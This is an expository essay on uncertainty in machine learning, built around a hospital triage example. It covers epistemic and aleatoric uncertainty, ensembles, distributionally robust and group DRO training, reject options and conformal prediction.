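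The argument depends on scoring one toss at a time. The technician gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, and the visitor gives it 1/3, so a loss on pairs of tosses could distinguish their beliefs. Machine learning rarely has such pairs because, as Bengs and colleagues point out, a dataset usually contains at most one case with any exact description. An engineer can treat similar patients as repeated tosses of one coin, but she has to assume which patients are similar, and she can't test that assumption in a region with no data.

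### Bayesian models and ensembles

Both papers suggest that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, and so needs a prior that influences the answer. A Bayesian model gives each candidate rule a weight before it sees any records, then multiplies that weight by the probability the rule assigned to the records. Its prediction is a weighted average over all the rules. One prior covers the whole sample, so its influence normally fades as records accumulate.

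Exact calculation is rarely feasible for a large neural network, so engineers often use an ensemble instead. They train several networks with different random seeds and treat them as a sample of the plausible rules. Each network outputs a single probability, which it can learn from a proper loss, so the problem with averaged losses doesn't arise. Because the engineers estimate uncertainty by comparing the networks afterwards, the training doesn't test whether the networks differ by the right amount.

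To measure the disagreement, researchers use the same split of entropy as Young does in the example with two rooms:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the terms on the right are the usual estimates of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. For a yes-or-no question, a prediction of p has entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), in units called nats. If one network outputs 0.1 and another 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the mutual information is

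H(0.5) − ½ · (H(0.1) + H(0.9)) = 0.69 − 0.33 ≈ 0.37 nats.

| What the models predict | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Every probability from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The average prediction is 50% in every row, but the mutual information differs. A hospital could have a doctor check the patients for whom the mutual information is high.

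### Agreement where there are no data

Mutual information measures disagreement among the models that the engineer happens to have, and these can agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Suppose two networks have learned slightly different curves for the probability of danger at pulse x:

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 120)/10)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 115)/12)).

At a pulse of 117, where the hospital has many records, the two networks give about 43% and 54%, and the mutual information is about 0.007 nats. At a pulse of 300, where it has no records, both give more than 99.9999%, and the mutual information is below a millionth of a nat. A rule that sends the cases with the most disagreement to a doctor would pick the wrong patient, the one with a pulse of 117. The networks agree at 300 because both extend the same kind of curve beyond the data, and more networks of the same type would also agree.

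Networks trained on the same data can also share its errors. Ten networks trained on the archive with missing files would all underestimate the danger to the same patients, and their predictions would agree more closely as the archive grew. Jiménez and Jürgens (2025) describe the general problem, in which bias that a method doesn't account for makes it overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

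Mutual information reflects an alternative only if at least one model in the collection represents it. An engineer could add networks trained on corrected records, but only if she already suspected that files were missing.

### How the estimates perform

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), an early benchmark, compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted images, among other data. Every method's estimates got worse as the distortion grew. Ensembles generally remained the most reliable, and correcting a network's confidence on undistorted images didn't help much once the images were distorted.

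The 50 image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained also disagreed much more often on images with objects in unusual settings than on ordinary ones. Disagreement often rises under distribution shift, so it is a useful warning, though its absence proves little.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) tested whether estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty measure different things, using methods ranging from ensembles to evidential networks. The two estimates had rank correlations of between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put the images in nearly the same order. They were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, which is an epistemic task, and at predicting where human labellers disagreed, which is an aleatoric one.

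A high correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates wouldn't by itself show that they fail to measure different things, since unfamiliar images may also tend to be ambiguous. It is harder to explain why each estimate worked equally well for the other's purpose. Part of the reason is that a network with no training on a kind of image hasn't learned how ambiguous such images are, so its aleatoric estimate is unreliable there too.

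Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the output of an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. The distance carried no information about ambiguity. So it seems possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty to some extent in practice, by building a different tool for each rather than splitting one total estimate. However, the distance still won't flag a patient who has a rare condition with ordinary symptoms.

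### Objections to the two categories

Some researchers think the estimates perform poorly because the categories are confused. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example that amounts to a coin with either two heads or two tails. Someone who has narrowed the possibilities to these two is in the third row of the table. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty by mutual information would put it at its maximum, because the two remaining models disagree completely. Others define it by how many models remain plausible and would put it close to its minimum, because only two are left out of infinitely many. A third group defines it by distance from the training data and would need to know how many similar cases the data contained.

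Both extreme answers are reasonable answers to different questions. Suppose again that you can bet 10 dollars at even odds. Seeing one trial toss of the two-sided coin makes your next bet worth 10 dollars, compared with 3.33 dollars for a coin for which every bias seemed equally likely. Mutual information is therefore useful for deciding whether to pay for evidence. The number of remaining models shows how much the evidence has already excluded.

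Kirchhof and colleagues find a similar conflict over aleatoric uncertainty. If danger rises slowly until the age of 70 and steeply afterwards, a straight line will make errors that no amount of data can remove. Some researchers call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric because it is irreducible for straight lines, while others call it epistemic because a curve would remove it. A hospital that reads the label "aleatoric" as "irreducible" might never try a curve.

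Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose replacing the two categories. They define uncertainty relative to a decision, as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log loss. In the triage example, where a missed emergency has a loss of 100 and a needless admission a loss of 1, the uncertainty about a patient with probability p of being in danger is the smaller of 100p and 1 − p. It is highest when p is about 1%, where both actions have the same expected loss, and about half as high at 50%, where admission is clearly right.

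The reducible part is then the amount by which we expect this uncertainty to fall with new data from a specified source. This is much clearer than debating whether the uncertainty is "really" epistemic. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the archive is complete and that files are missing. If she has to decide now, she should admit patients with the symptoms, at an expected loss of 0.97 per patient. If she first checks the front desk's log, she can make them wait when the archive is complete, and the expected loss falls to 0.73. The log can therefore reduce the uncertainty by about 0.25, while more files from the archive would not reduce it at all.

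On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that it can be very inaccurate when data are few, even in simple cases with the right type of model. It is still good at choosing which examples to label next, possibly because it tracks what the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters. But their framework has the same weakness as ensembles, because calculating the expected fall in uncertainty usually requires the model to simulate future data. They warn that uncertainty computed from a model alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it.

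*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* also questions the categories and proposes judging a forecaster by betting instead. No one should be able to combine bets at her prices into a guaranteed loss for her, as in Ramsey and de Finetti's argument, and a sceptic who bets against her should not be able to exploit her.

Defenders can accept much of this. *JUCAL* (2026), which adjusts both kinds of estimate together in classification tasks, agrees that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. It defines epistemic uncertainty as what would disappear if one knew the true probabilities for the inputs at hand, and that definition holds up against most of the counterexamples. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the terms convey a rough intention and still matter during training, particularly for choosing examples to label. They ask authors to state which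 definition they are using, which seems right. The disputed cases show that one number can't serve every purpose, but there is still a difference between a patient who resembles a thousand earlier patients and one who resembles none.

Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, keeps single-category training labels but changes the network's output. These networks assign belief to sets of answers, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between the members. The thesis reports that they detect unfamiliar images better than traditional approaches do. The theorems about distributions over probabilities don't directly cover such outputs. But each training image still shows one animal, so the data don't show how much belief should stay undivided.

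### What changes for language models

A chatbot can ask a question before it answers. Someone who asks whether a pulse of 130 is dangerous may have just run up the stairs, and the chatbot can find out. Given only the original message, the uncertainty is irreducible, but a single follow-up question may remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries are ambiguous in some way. They conclude that it becomes a matter of choice which uncertainties count as reducible, and would rather have a chatbot explain in words what it is unsure about and why. (They accept that a number is better when another program has to act on it.)

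By contrast, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* widens the term "epistemic" to cover any uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce, such as asking the user, looking something up or rewording the prompt. It also criticises earlier work that measured how much clarification reduces uncertainty, classified that amount as aleatoric (irreducible), and then recommended asking the user for clarification.

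*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) departs further from the usual definitions. It has a language model sort wrong answers to factual questions, labelling an error "epistemic" if the answer was confident and "aleatoric" if it was hedged. Uncertainty that comes from not knowing a fact is usually called epistemic, so labelling hedged errors "aleatoric" is close to the reverse of what most readers would expect.

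Another difficulty is that few people can afford to train ten copies of a large language model to see where they disagree. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) approximates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, using what it describes as the only known variance-based method that is affordable at this scale.

Factual questions are easier than triage in one respect. A person's birthday isn't a matter of chance, so all the uncertainty about it is epistemic, and there is no aleatoric part to separate out. Trainers can also observe whether an answer was right, so they can use a proper scoring rule to teach a model how often its answers to a certain kind of question are correct. Nothing in the results of Bengs and colleagues prevents this. If the model's guesses at obscure birthdays are right 1 time in 365, the loss is lowest when it gives them a confidence of about 0.3%.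 But a low average loss on the training questions doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence will be reliable on kinds of question the training data don't contain.

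## Objectives that allow for an unknown distribution

A model trained in the usual way doesn't reliably show where its predictions are uncertain, but its designer can build her own uncertainty about future data into the training objective. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) treats the records as representative of future patients. She can instead specify the set of distributions she considers possible in deployment, called the ambiguity set, and look for the rule that does best across that set. She then has to decide what "best" means when a rule does well under one distribution and badly under another.

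### Two rules for an unknown clinic

Suppose the hospital has narrowed its candidates to two rules. Rule 1 errs on 2% of ordinary patients and 60% of patients with the rare condition, while rule 2 errs on 3% and 10%. Another clinic will use the tool, but the hospital doesn't know which one, only that the rare condition affects between 0.01% and 5% of its patients. If that share is s, the overall error rates are

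- rule 1: 0.02 + 0.58s
- rule 2: 0.03 + 0.07s.

At the hospital, s is 0.0001. ERM therefore picks rule 1, with an error rate of 0.0201 against 0.0300.

A designer who wants to account for every share in the range can choose among several criteria. In what follows, R(h, s) is the error rate of rule h when the share is s, and R*(s) is the lowest error rate that any candidate rule reaches at that share.

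- Worst-case risk is the highest value of R(h, s) in the range.
- Worst-case regret is the highest value of R(h, s) − R*(s), the errors that a better choice of rule would have avoided.
- The worst-case ratio is the highest value of R(h, s) / R*(s).

In each case she picks the rule with the lowest figure.

| Criterion | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk at the hospital (ERM) | 0.0201 | 0.0300 | Rule 1 |
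| Worst-case risk | 0.0490 | 0.0335 | Rule 2 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.0155 | 0.0099 | Rule 2 |
| Worst-case ratio | 1.46 | 1.50 | Rule 1 |

Rule 1 does worst relative to rule 2 when the share is 5%, where it makes 155 more errors per 10,000 patients. Rule 2 does worst at 0.01%, where it makes 99 more than rule 1. Regret is the number of extra errors, so rule 2 is better by that measure. The ratio divides by the errors of the better rule, which makes 201 at 0.01% and 335 at 5%. The 99 extra errors are a larger proportion of 201 than the 155 are of 335, so rule 1 is better by the ratio.

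Varshney proposed the regret and the ratio as machine learning's counterparts of the safety margin and the safety factor. His symbol for the unknown can stand for the mix of patients, errors in the labels, or which few patients a small clinic happens to see. He allows designers to limit these quantities as well as minimise them, and limiting them is closer to what bridge builders do. A limit of 1.5 on the ratio would permit both rules, while 1.2 would permit neither. The analogy is loose because a bridge's spare strength also helps against failures that nobody foresaw, whereas these criteria protect only against distributions in the set.

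Varshney doesn't say when to use which criterion, but the disagreement in the table mostly disappears once the losses reflect harm. We can use the earlier losses of 100 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless admission, and assume that all errors on patients with the rare condition are missed emergencies and all other errors are needless admissions. The worst-case loss is then 3.02 for rule 1 and 0.53 for rule 2, the worst-case regret is 2.49 for rule 1 and 0.005 for rule 2, and the worst-case ratio is 5.7 for rule 1 and 1.2 for rule 2. Rule 2 is now better on all three criteria. ERM on the hospital's records still selects rule 1, which has an average loss of 0.026, compared with 0.031 for rule 2.

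### Where a Bayesian would disagree

A Bayesian would give each possible share a probability and choose the rule with the lowest expected loss. Because both error rates are linear in s, her choice depends only on the expected share, however uncertain she is. If every error counts the same, she picks rule 1 when the expected share is below about 2% and rule 2 when it is higher.

One manager knows that the rare condition affects exactly 1.5% of the new clinic's patients. Another thinks there is a 70% chance that the tool will go to a clinic where 0.01% of patients have the condition, and a 30% chance that it will go to a referral centre where 5% do, so she also expects about 1.5%. If they are Bayesians, both pick rule 1. If they minimise worst-case risk or regret, the first manager still picks rule 1, but the second picks rule 2.

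This is the disagreement between Savage and Ellsberg in the form of a training objective. It is also a cleaner test than Möller's energy plants, since the expected error rates are the same for both managers and only their knowledge differs. The Bayesian can point out that rule 2 costs the uncertain manager about 23 extra errors per 10,000 patients on average. Her opponent can ask where the 30% came from, since the Bayesian answer changes at about 39%, and few people could defend a figure that precisely. (The Bayesian can reply that near 39% the two rules have almost the same expected error rate, so a small mistake in the probability costs little.)

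With the losses of 100 and 1, the Bayesian switches to rule 2 when the expected share reaches 0.02%, and a 0.2% chance that the tool will go to the referral centre is enough to reach it. She and the pessimist then disagree only if she is almost certain that the tool won't go there.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prove in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters and the sets involved are well behaved, the rule with the lowest worst-case risk also has the lowest expected loss under some single distribution in the ambiguity set. In the triage example, a Bayesian who was sure that the share was 5% would pick rule 2. Someone who minimises worst-case risk therefore acts like a Bayesian with pessimistic beliefs, except that those beliefs depend on which outcomes would be harmful and not on evidence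 about which are likely.

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Suppose one rule is always right about group A and always wrong about group B, a second is the reverse, and a third errs on 60% of each. Whatever the mix of groups, one of the lopsided rules has an average error rate of 50% or less, so no single distribution favours the third rule. But its worst-case risk is 60% and theirs is 100%. (Tossing a coin for each patient to choose between the lopsided rules would do better still, at 50% for each group.)

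### What to put in the set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns worst-case risk into a training method. It looks for the rule h that minimises

max over Q in U of E_Q[L(h(x), y)],

where U is the ambiguity set and E_Q is the expected value under distribution Q. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, describe many robust training methods by three choices: a reference distribution, a set of distributions around it, and a principle for reducing the set to one number, such as taking the worst case. ERM fits the same description. Its reference distribution is the training sample, and its set contains nothing else.

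Researchers often define the set as a "ball", meaning every distribution within some distance of the training data. With the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the distance, the ball contains reweighted versions of the records, in which some patients count more and others less. With the Wasserstein distance, it contains versions in which the patients' measurements differ slightly, such as every pulse being a few beats higher.

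A KL ball is a poor choice for the triage tool. It needs a radius of about 0.26 to include the referral centre, but the worst distribution in a ball of that size gives extra weight to every patient the rule gets wrong, with or without the rare condition, rather than matching the referral centre. In the worst case, rule 1 errs on about 19% of patients and rule 2 on about 22%, so the designer picks rule 1, as ERM does. This happens at any radius, because adding weight to each rule's errors leaves the rule with more errors in the original data with the higher worst-case error. Hanselle and colleagues cite a general proof from 2018 that, with the usual losses for classification, DRO over unstructured sets of this type reduces to ERM.

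A KL ball also can't account for a condition that is missing from the records, because it only reweights the patients already there. A Wasserstein ball can include new patients who are close to the recorded ones. But the common version alters only the inputs, so it assumes that the right answer for each altered patient is the same as for the original, which is another inductive bias.

Sagawa and colleagues say that models trained against a broad set of distributions may be "overly pessimistic", because the set includes implausible distributions. They use prior knowledge to divide the training cases into groups, and let only the proportions of the groups vary. The average loss over a mixture of groups can't exceed the average loss of the worst-off group, so the worst mixture consists entirely of that group. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest average loss of any group. *Learning Across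 Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients grouped by which tests their doctors ordered. The proportions of these groups may change as clinical practice changes.

Varshney and Alemzadeh instead propose limiting inequality between groups with a kind of safety factor, which caps the harm to a protected group at 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. (The formula printed in their paper omits the division by group size, which would make it very lenient towards harm to a small group.) Patients with the rare condition have 30 times the average error rate of other patients under rule 1 and 3.3 times under rule 2, so neither rule would pass, but a rule that erred on 60% of patients in every group would. Minimising the highest group loss avoids that result, since making one group worse off does not in itself lower the highest loss.

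### Training for the worst-off group

Group DRO alternates between raising the weight of groups with a high loss and adjusting the model to lower the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues report that this takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Their three tasks each contained a misleading clue. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, few blond people are men. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, contradictions often contain words such as "never". The rare groups are those for which the clue points to the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each method got right.

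| Task | Smallest training group | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Accuracy on the worst-off groups rose by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Giving groups more weight in proportion to their rarity worked nearly as well on the two image tasks, but its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was only 64.8%, slightly lower than ERM's.

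Changing the objective alone did not produce these gains. Large networks can fit every training case, including the 56 water birds on land, and a network with no training loss on any group minimises both the ERM and group DRO objectives. With standard settings, group DRO had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large parameters.

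They also added an allowance of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the designer chooses. This is much like applying structural risk minimisation (SRM) to each group separately. It gives small groups more weight in training, because results on them carry over less reliably to new cases. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. More recently, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) used the same allowance with groups that a program had estimated.

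### Later results

When Hanselle and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment, group DRO's advantage was much smaller. ERM classified 76.6% of the worst group correctly, and versions of group DRO classified between 79.7% and 81.4% correctly. They attribute the group methods' lower figures to using one fixed training recipe, whereas Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method. Their recipe also used the standard penalty on large parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues had found too weak. The two results are therefore compatible, but someone who changes only the objective should expect a gain closer to 4 points than to 28.

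The smallest groups in Sagawa and colleagues' three tasks had between 56 and 1,521 training cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO in harder conditions, mostly with 8 training cases and 2 validation cases in each rare group. They applied it to networks that had already learned a misleading clue. One task was to find cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals, where the slides' colour differed between the hospitals and gave a clue to the answer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one version of this task and from 42.1% to 75.6% in another, but fell from 7.3% to 4.8% in a task about smiling faces.

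Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons, better than one might expect from 8 cases. But Delzer and Bender warn that choosing between versions of a model becomes unreliable when the rare groups have so few validation cases. For example, a version can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on a group with two validation cases.

Group DRO also requires a group label for each training case. Delzer and Bender tried a tool that infers the groups from how a network makes its decisions, but for four of the nine datasets they couldn't get labels good enough to use. *ProME* (2026) constructs substitute groups for training, but still uses the real group labels of the validation cases to select a model. A hospital that doesn't record the rare condition would not have those labels for either its training or its validation cases.

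Hanselle and colleagues also compared several robust methods on other kinds of shift, and no method was best on all of them. On photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, Wasserstein DRO lowered the error rate from 25.1% to 19.5%. It reduced errors for 15 of the distortions but increased them for fog and altered contrast.

Their other main test used a reward model, a program that predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. It learned from comparisons of the answers' helpfulness and was tested on comparisons of their harmlessness. ERM was wrong 49.0% of the time, hardly better than chance. Hanselle and colleagues then searched through combinations of robust methods. The error rate was 47.4% when they used more helpfulness data to choose the combination, and 32.1% when they used some of the harmlessness data. A little information about deployment helped far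 more here than a robust objective chosen without it, as in the DomainBed test with coloured digits.

### Is the set just another guess?

A designer who doesn't know the deployment distribution has to choose a set of distributions that contains it, and critics can fairly ask how she would know that it does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) shows how this choice can fail. Group methods assume that the proportions of the groups may change but that the distribution within each group does not. In tests where the kinds of case within the rare group changed, most of the methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one lost about 34.7% on CelebA. The paper proposes sets that also allow for changes within groups, and reports much better results under these changes. The designer still has to guess how large the changes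 could be.

ERM relies on an even stronger assumption, since its set has only one member. A range can also be wrong without leading to the wrong choice. If the new clinic had a share of 20%, far outside the range, rule 2 would still be the right choice, with an error rate of 4.4% against 13.6%. It would be more serious if the condition took a different form at the new clinic, because the 60% and 10% might no longer apply. A manager can at least read a statement such as "between 0.01% and 5%" and object to it, which is harder with an unwritten assumption.

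### The price of caution

Suppose a third rule errs on 9% of all patients, whether or not they have the rare condition. Group DRO ranks it above rule 2 because the worst-off group's error rate falls from 10% to 9%. But the third rule makes fewer errors overall than rule 2 only if more than about 86% of patients have the condition. At the referral centre, it would err on 9% of patients, compared with 3.35% for rule 2. The hospital can avoid this problem by considering only the range of prevalences it believes possible, 0.01% to 5%, instead of every mixture.

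Minimising worst-case risk can also go wrong when one group is hard to predict. If half the patients in some group are in danger and nothing in their descriptions shows which half, every rule errs on 50% of them. Any rule that does no worse elsewhere then has a worst-case risk of 50%, so a rule that errs on 2% of the other patients scores the same as one that errs on 40%. Regret separates these rules because it subtracts the errors that no rule could avoid. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that DRO doesn't guarantee low regret under every distribution in the set, and propose minimising the worst-case regret instead. However, regret requires an estimate of the best achievable risk for each distribution, which takes data that the designer may not have.

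Another option is to ignore the most extreme cases. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes quantile risk minimisation, which looks for a model that does well with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If 95 of the 100 clinics that might use the tool have a share below 1% and the other five are referral centres, a designer who plans for 90% of clinics picks rule 1. That choice is sensible for most clinics but bad for patients with the rare condition at the five referral centres. The designer also needs a probability for each kind of clinic, which brings her closer to the Bayesian position.

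In practice, caution often lowers accuracy only slightly. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares methods on test data with increasing amounts of shift. Without any shift, DRO was 77.5% accurate and ERM 78.5%. With the largest shift, DRO was 69.9% accurate and ERM 67.1%. The paper's own method, which is meant to be less cautious than DRO, scored 77.6% without shift and 72.0% with the largest shift, though independent tests would be more convincing.

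Pessimism is sometimes the wrong response. If the tool gets a patient's record wrong, the patient may have a rare condition, or a clerk may have entered the wrong answer. A worst-case method gives the record more weight, which helps in the first case but trains the tool on an error in the second. Hanselle and colleagues therefore include optimistic methods, which give such records less weight, and use validation data to choose between the optimistic and worst-case methods. This works only if the validation data contain enough rare cases and are labelled correctly.

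### Error rates that nobody has measured

The two-rule example assumed that the hospital knows how often each rule fails on patients with the rare condition, but its 10,000 records probably contain at most one such patient. If either error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the worst-case risk at a share of 5% is 0.0690 for rule 1 and 0.0785 for rule 2. Rule 1 now has the lower worst-case risk because the rules differ only in their known performance on ordinary patients. Worst-case regret and the worst-case ratio also favour rule 1. All the criteria therefore favour the same rule as ERM, even though it would do much worse than rule 2 at the referral centre.

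A small test can fix this, but choosing a different criterion cannot. In a test on ten patients with the condition, rule 1 would get about six wrong and rule 2 about one. The referral centre is the best place to run it because it sees far more of these patients. If nobody has identified the condition, there is no group to test, and so no error rate to put into the objective.

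## Safety measures outside the training objective

A hospital that can't identify the rare condition in its records can't train the tool to handle it, but it can still control how people use the tool. Engineers in older fields rely heavily on such measures. Möller and Hansson sorted 24 principles of engineering safety into four families, which deal with epistemic uncertainty in different ways. Varshney found counterparts in machine learning for each family.

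| Family | Older engineering | Machine learning | Effect on epistemic uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherently safe design | Fireproof materials in place of flammable ones | Readable models, causal features | Makes it irrelevant for the excluded hazard |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that can carry twice its load | Worst-case criteria | Limits harm while it remains |
| Safe fail | A handle that stops the train if the driver lets go | The reject option | Limits harm while it remains |
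| Procedural safeguards | Inspections, training, warnings | Audits, monitoring, staged release | Inspection and monitoring reduce it, while warnings only limit harm |

An airship designer who replaces hydrogen with helium no longer needs to know what might have ignited the hydrogen. The grouping of safety principles isn't fixed. The later *Handbook of Safety Principles*, to which Möller and Hansson both contributed, has one part on safety reserves that includes barriers, and another on "Information and Control".

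### Models that people can read

Varshney's examples of inherently safe design are models that people can interpret and models that exclude features with no causal relation to the outcome. A complex model may use a quirk of its training data that nobody notices. If a model's rules are readable, someone can find the quirk and delete it, as the IBM team did with the contract features. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't count adding an explanation to a complex model afterwards as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule that makes the predictions. They expect readable models to score somewhat lower on ordinary tests and think the loss can be worth it.

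Comparing a readable model to replacing hydrogen with helium overstates the safety benefit of readability. Helium doesn't burn even when nobody is paying attention, but a readable model is safer only if someone reads it and recognises the fault, so readability is closer to an inspection than to a change of material.

People don't always recognise a model's faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its output, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This result doesn't refute Varshney, since the participants were lay people judging one flat at a time, whereas the IBM team read the whole model.

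The evidence on causal features is also discouraging. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 tasks in areas such as health and employment. In every task, a model that used all the available features was more accurate in a new setting than one that used only causal features. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new setting. However, these results are about average accuracy under the shifts in the data, and a feature that helps on average can still fail badly in one setting.

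Removing non-causal features wouldn't have solved the pneumonia problem either. Asthma affects a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia, so a designer who kept only causal features would have had good reason to keep asthma. She needed to know whether asthmatic patients would still get intensive care.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applies Varshney's four families of safety measures to self-driving cars, describes inherently safe AI as still far off. Limiting where critical learned components may operate is a more modest measure that comes closer to removing the hazard. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reports that industrial standards suggest such limits. For example, if the triage tool's training records contain no children, the hospital can send all children straight to a nurse, so it doesn't need to know how the tool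 would treat them.

### What it costs to ask a doctor

A reject option gives the tool a third answer, "ask someone else", with its own loss. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the best rule for using it. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and passing the case on has a loss of d, the tool should answer only when its preferred answer has a probability of at least 1 − d, because below that the expected loss from answering is higher than d.

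The triage tool has unequal costs, 100 for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless admission. Let p be the probability that a patient is in danger, and suppose that a doctor's review costs 0.2 and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are then

- waiting: 100p
- admission: 1 − p
- review: 0.2.

The tool should make patients wait if p is below 0.2%, admit them if p is above 80%, and otherwise call a doctor. If the loss from a doctor's review were more than 0.99, either waiting or admission would always have a lower expected loss.

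If the doctor also makes mistakes, missing 1 emergency in 20, the expected loss from a review is 0.2 + 5p, and the upper cut-off falls from 80% to about 13%. Patients whose probability of an emergency is between 13% and 80% should then go straight to a bed, because the doctor might wrongly send them home.

Chow's rule assumes that p is correct, but a model can be confident and wrong in a region without training cases. If it gives a patient whose condition is absent from the training data a 0.05% chance of being in danger, the rule makes her wait without seeing a doctor. Varshney therefore recommends that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features, whatever the model's confidence.

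### How many similar patients are enough

A trigger for such cases has to measure how much evidence the records contain about similar patients. With these costs and a perfect doctor, waiting is justified only if p, the probability that the patient is in danger, is below 0.2%. If p were exactly 0.2%, the chance of finding nobody in danger among n similar past patients would be 0.998ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 1,500. So the hospital could require records of about 1,500 similar patients, none of them in danger, before it lets the tool make someone wait without a review.

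Ten thousand records can contain at most six separate groups of that size. Groups that broad would mix patients who differ in important ways. If the hospital used narrower groups, most would have too few records, and almost everyone would be sent to the doctor. The hospital can lower the required number by assuming, for example, that danger changes smoothly with age, but then it is relying on inductive bias again.

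Engineers often estimate a probability density instead of counting, and treat an input as unfamiliar if its density is low. But the density depends on how the input is recorded. Suppose a nurse records pulses in beats per minute, and a pulse of 50 has three times the density of a pulse of 150. If she records the seconds between beats instead, the density of the faster pulse relative to the slower one is multiplied by (150/50)² = 9. The pulse of 150 then has three times the density, so the pulse of 50 looks more unusual even though the patients are the same.

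Density estimates can also mislead on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model to estimate the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data.

Like the Mahalanobis distance, even a perfect density estimate wouldn't flag a patient who has the rare condition but an ordinary description.

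Language models have a related problem knowing when to decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary details or contain a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average. Newer models may do better, but the results show that a model can improve at solving problems without improving at recognising the ones it can't solve.

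### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be correct. For the triage tool, a small version with a 90% target works as follows:

1. Take 19 patients whose records played no part in training and whose right answers are known.
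2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the tool assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the tool did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 18th lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, keep every answer whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

If a patient has a 10% chance of being in danger, the model's prediction set contains only "can wait". If the chance is 50%, the set contains both answers, and the hospital can send the patient to a doctor.

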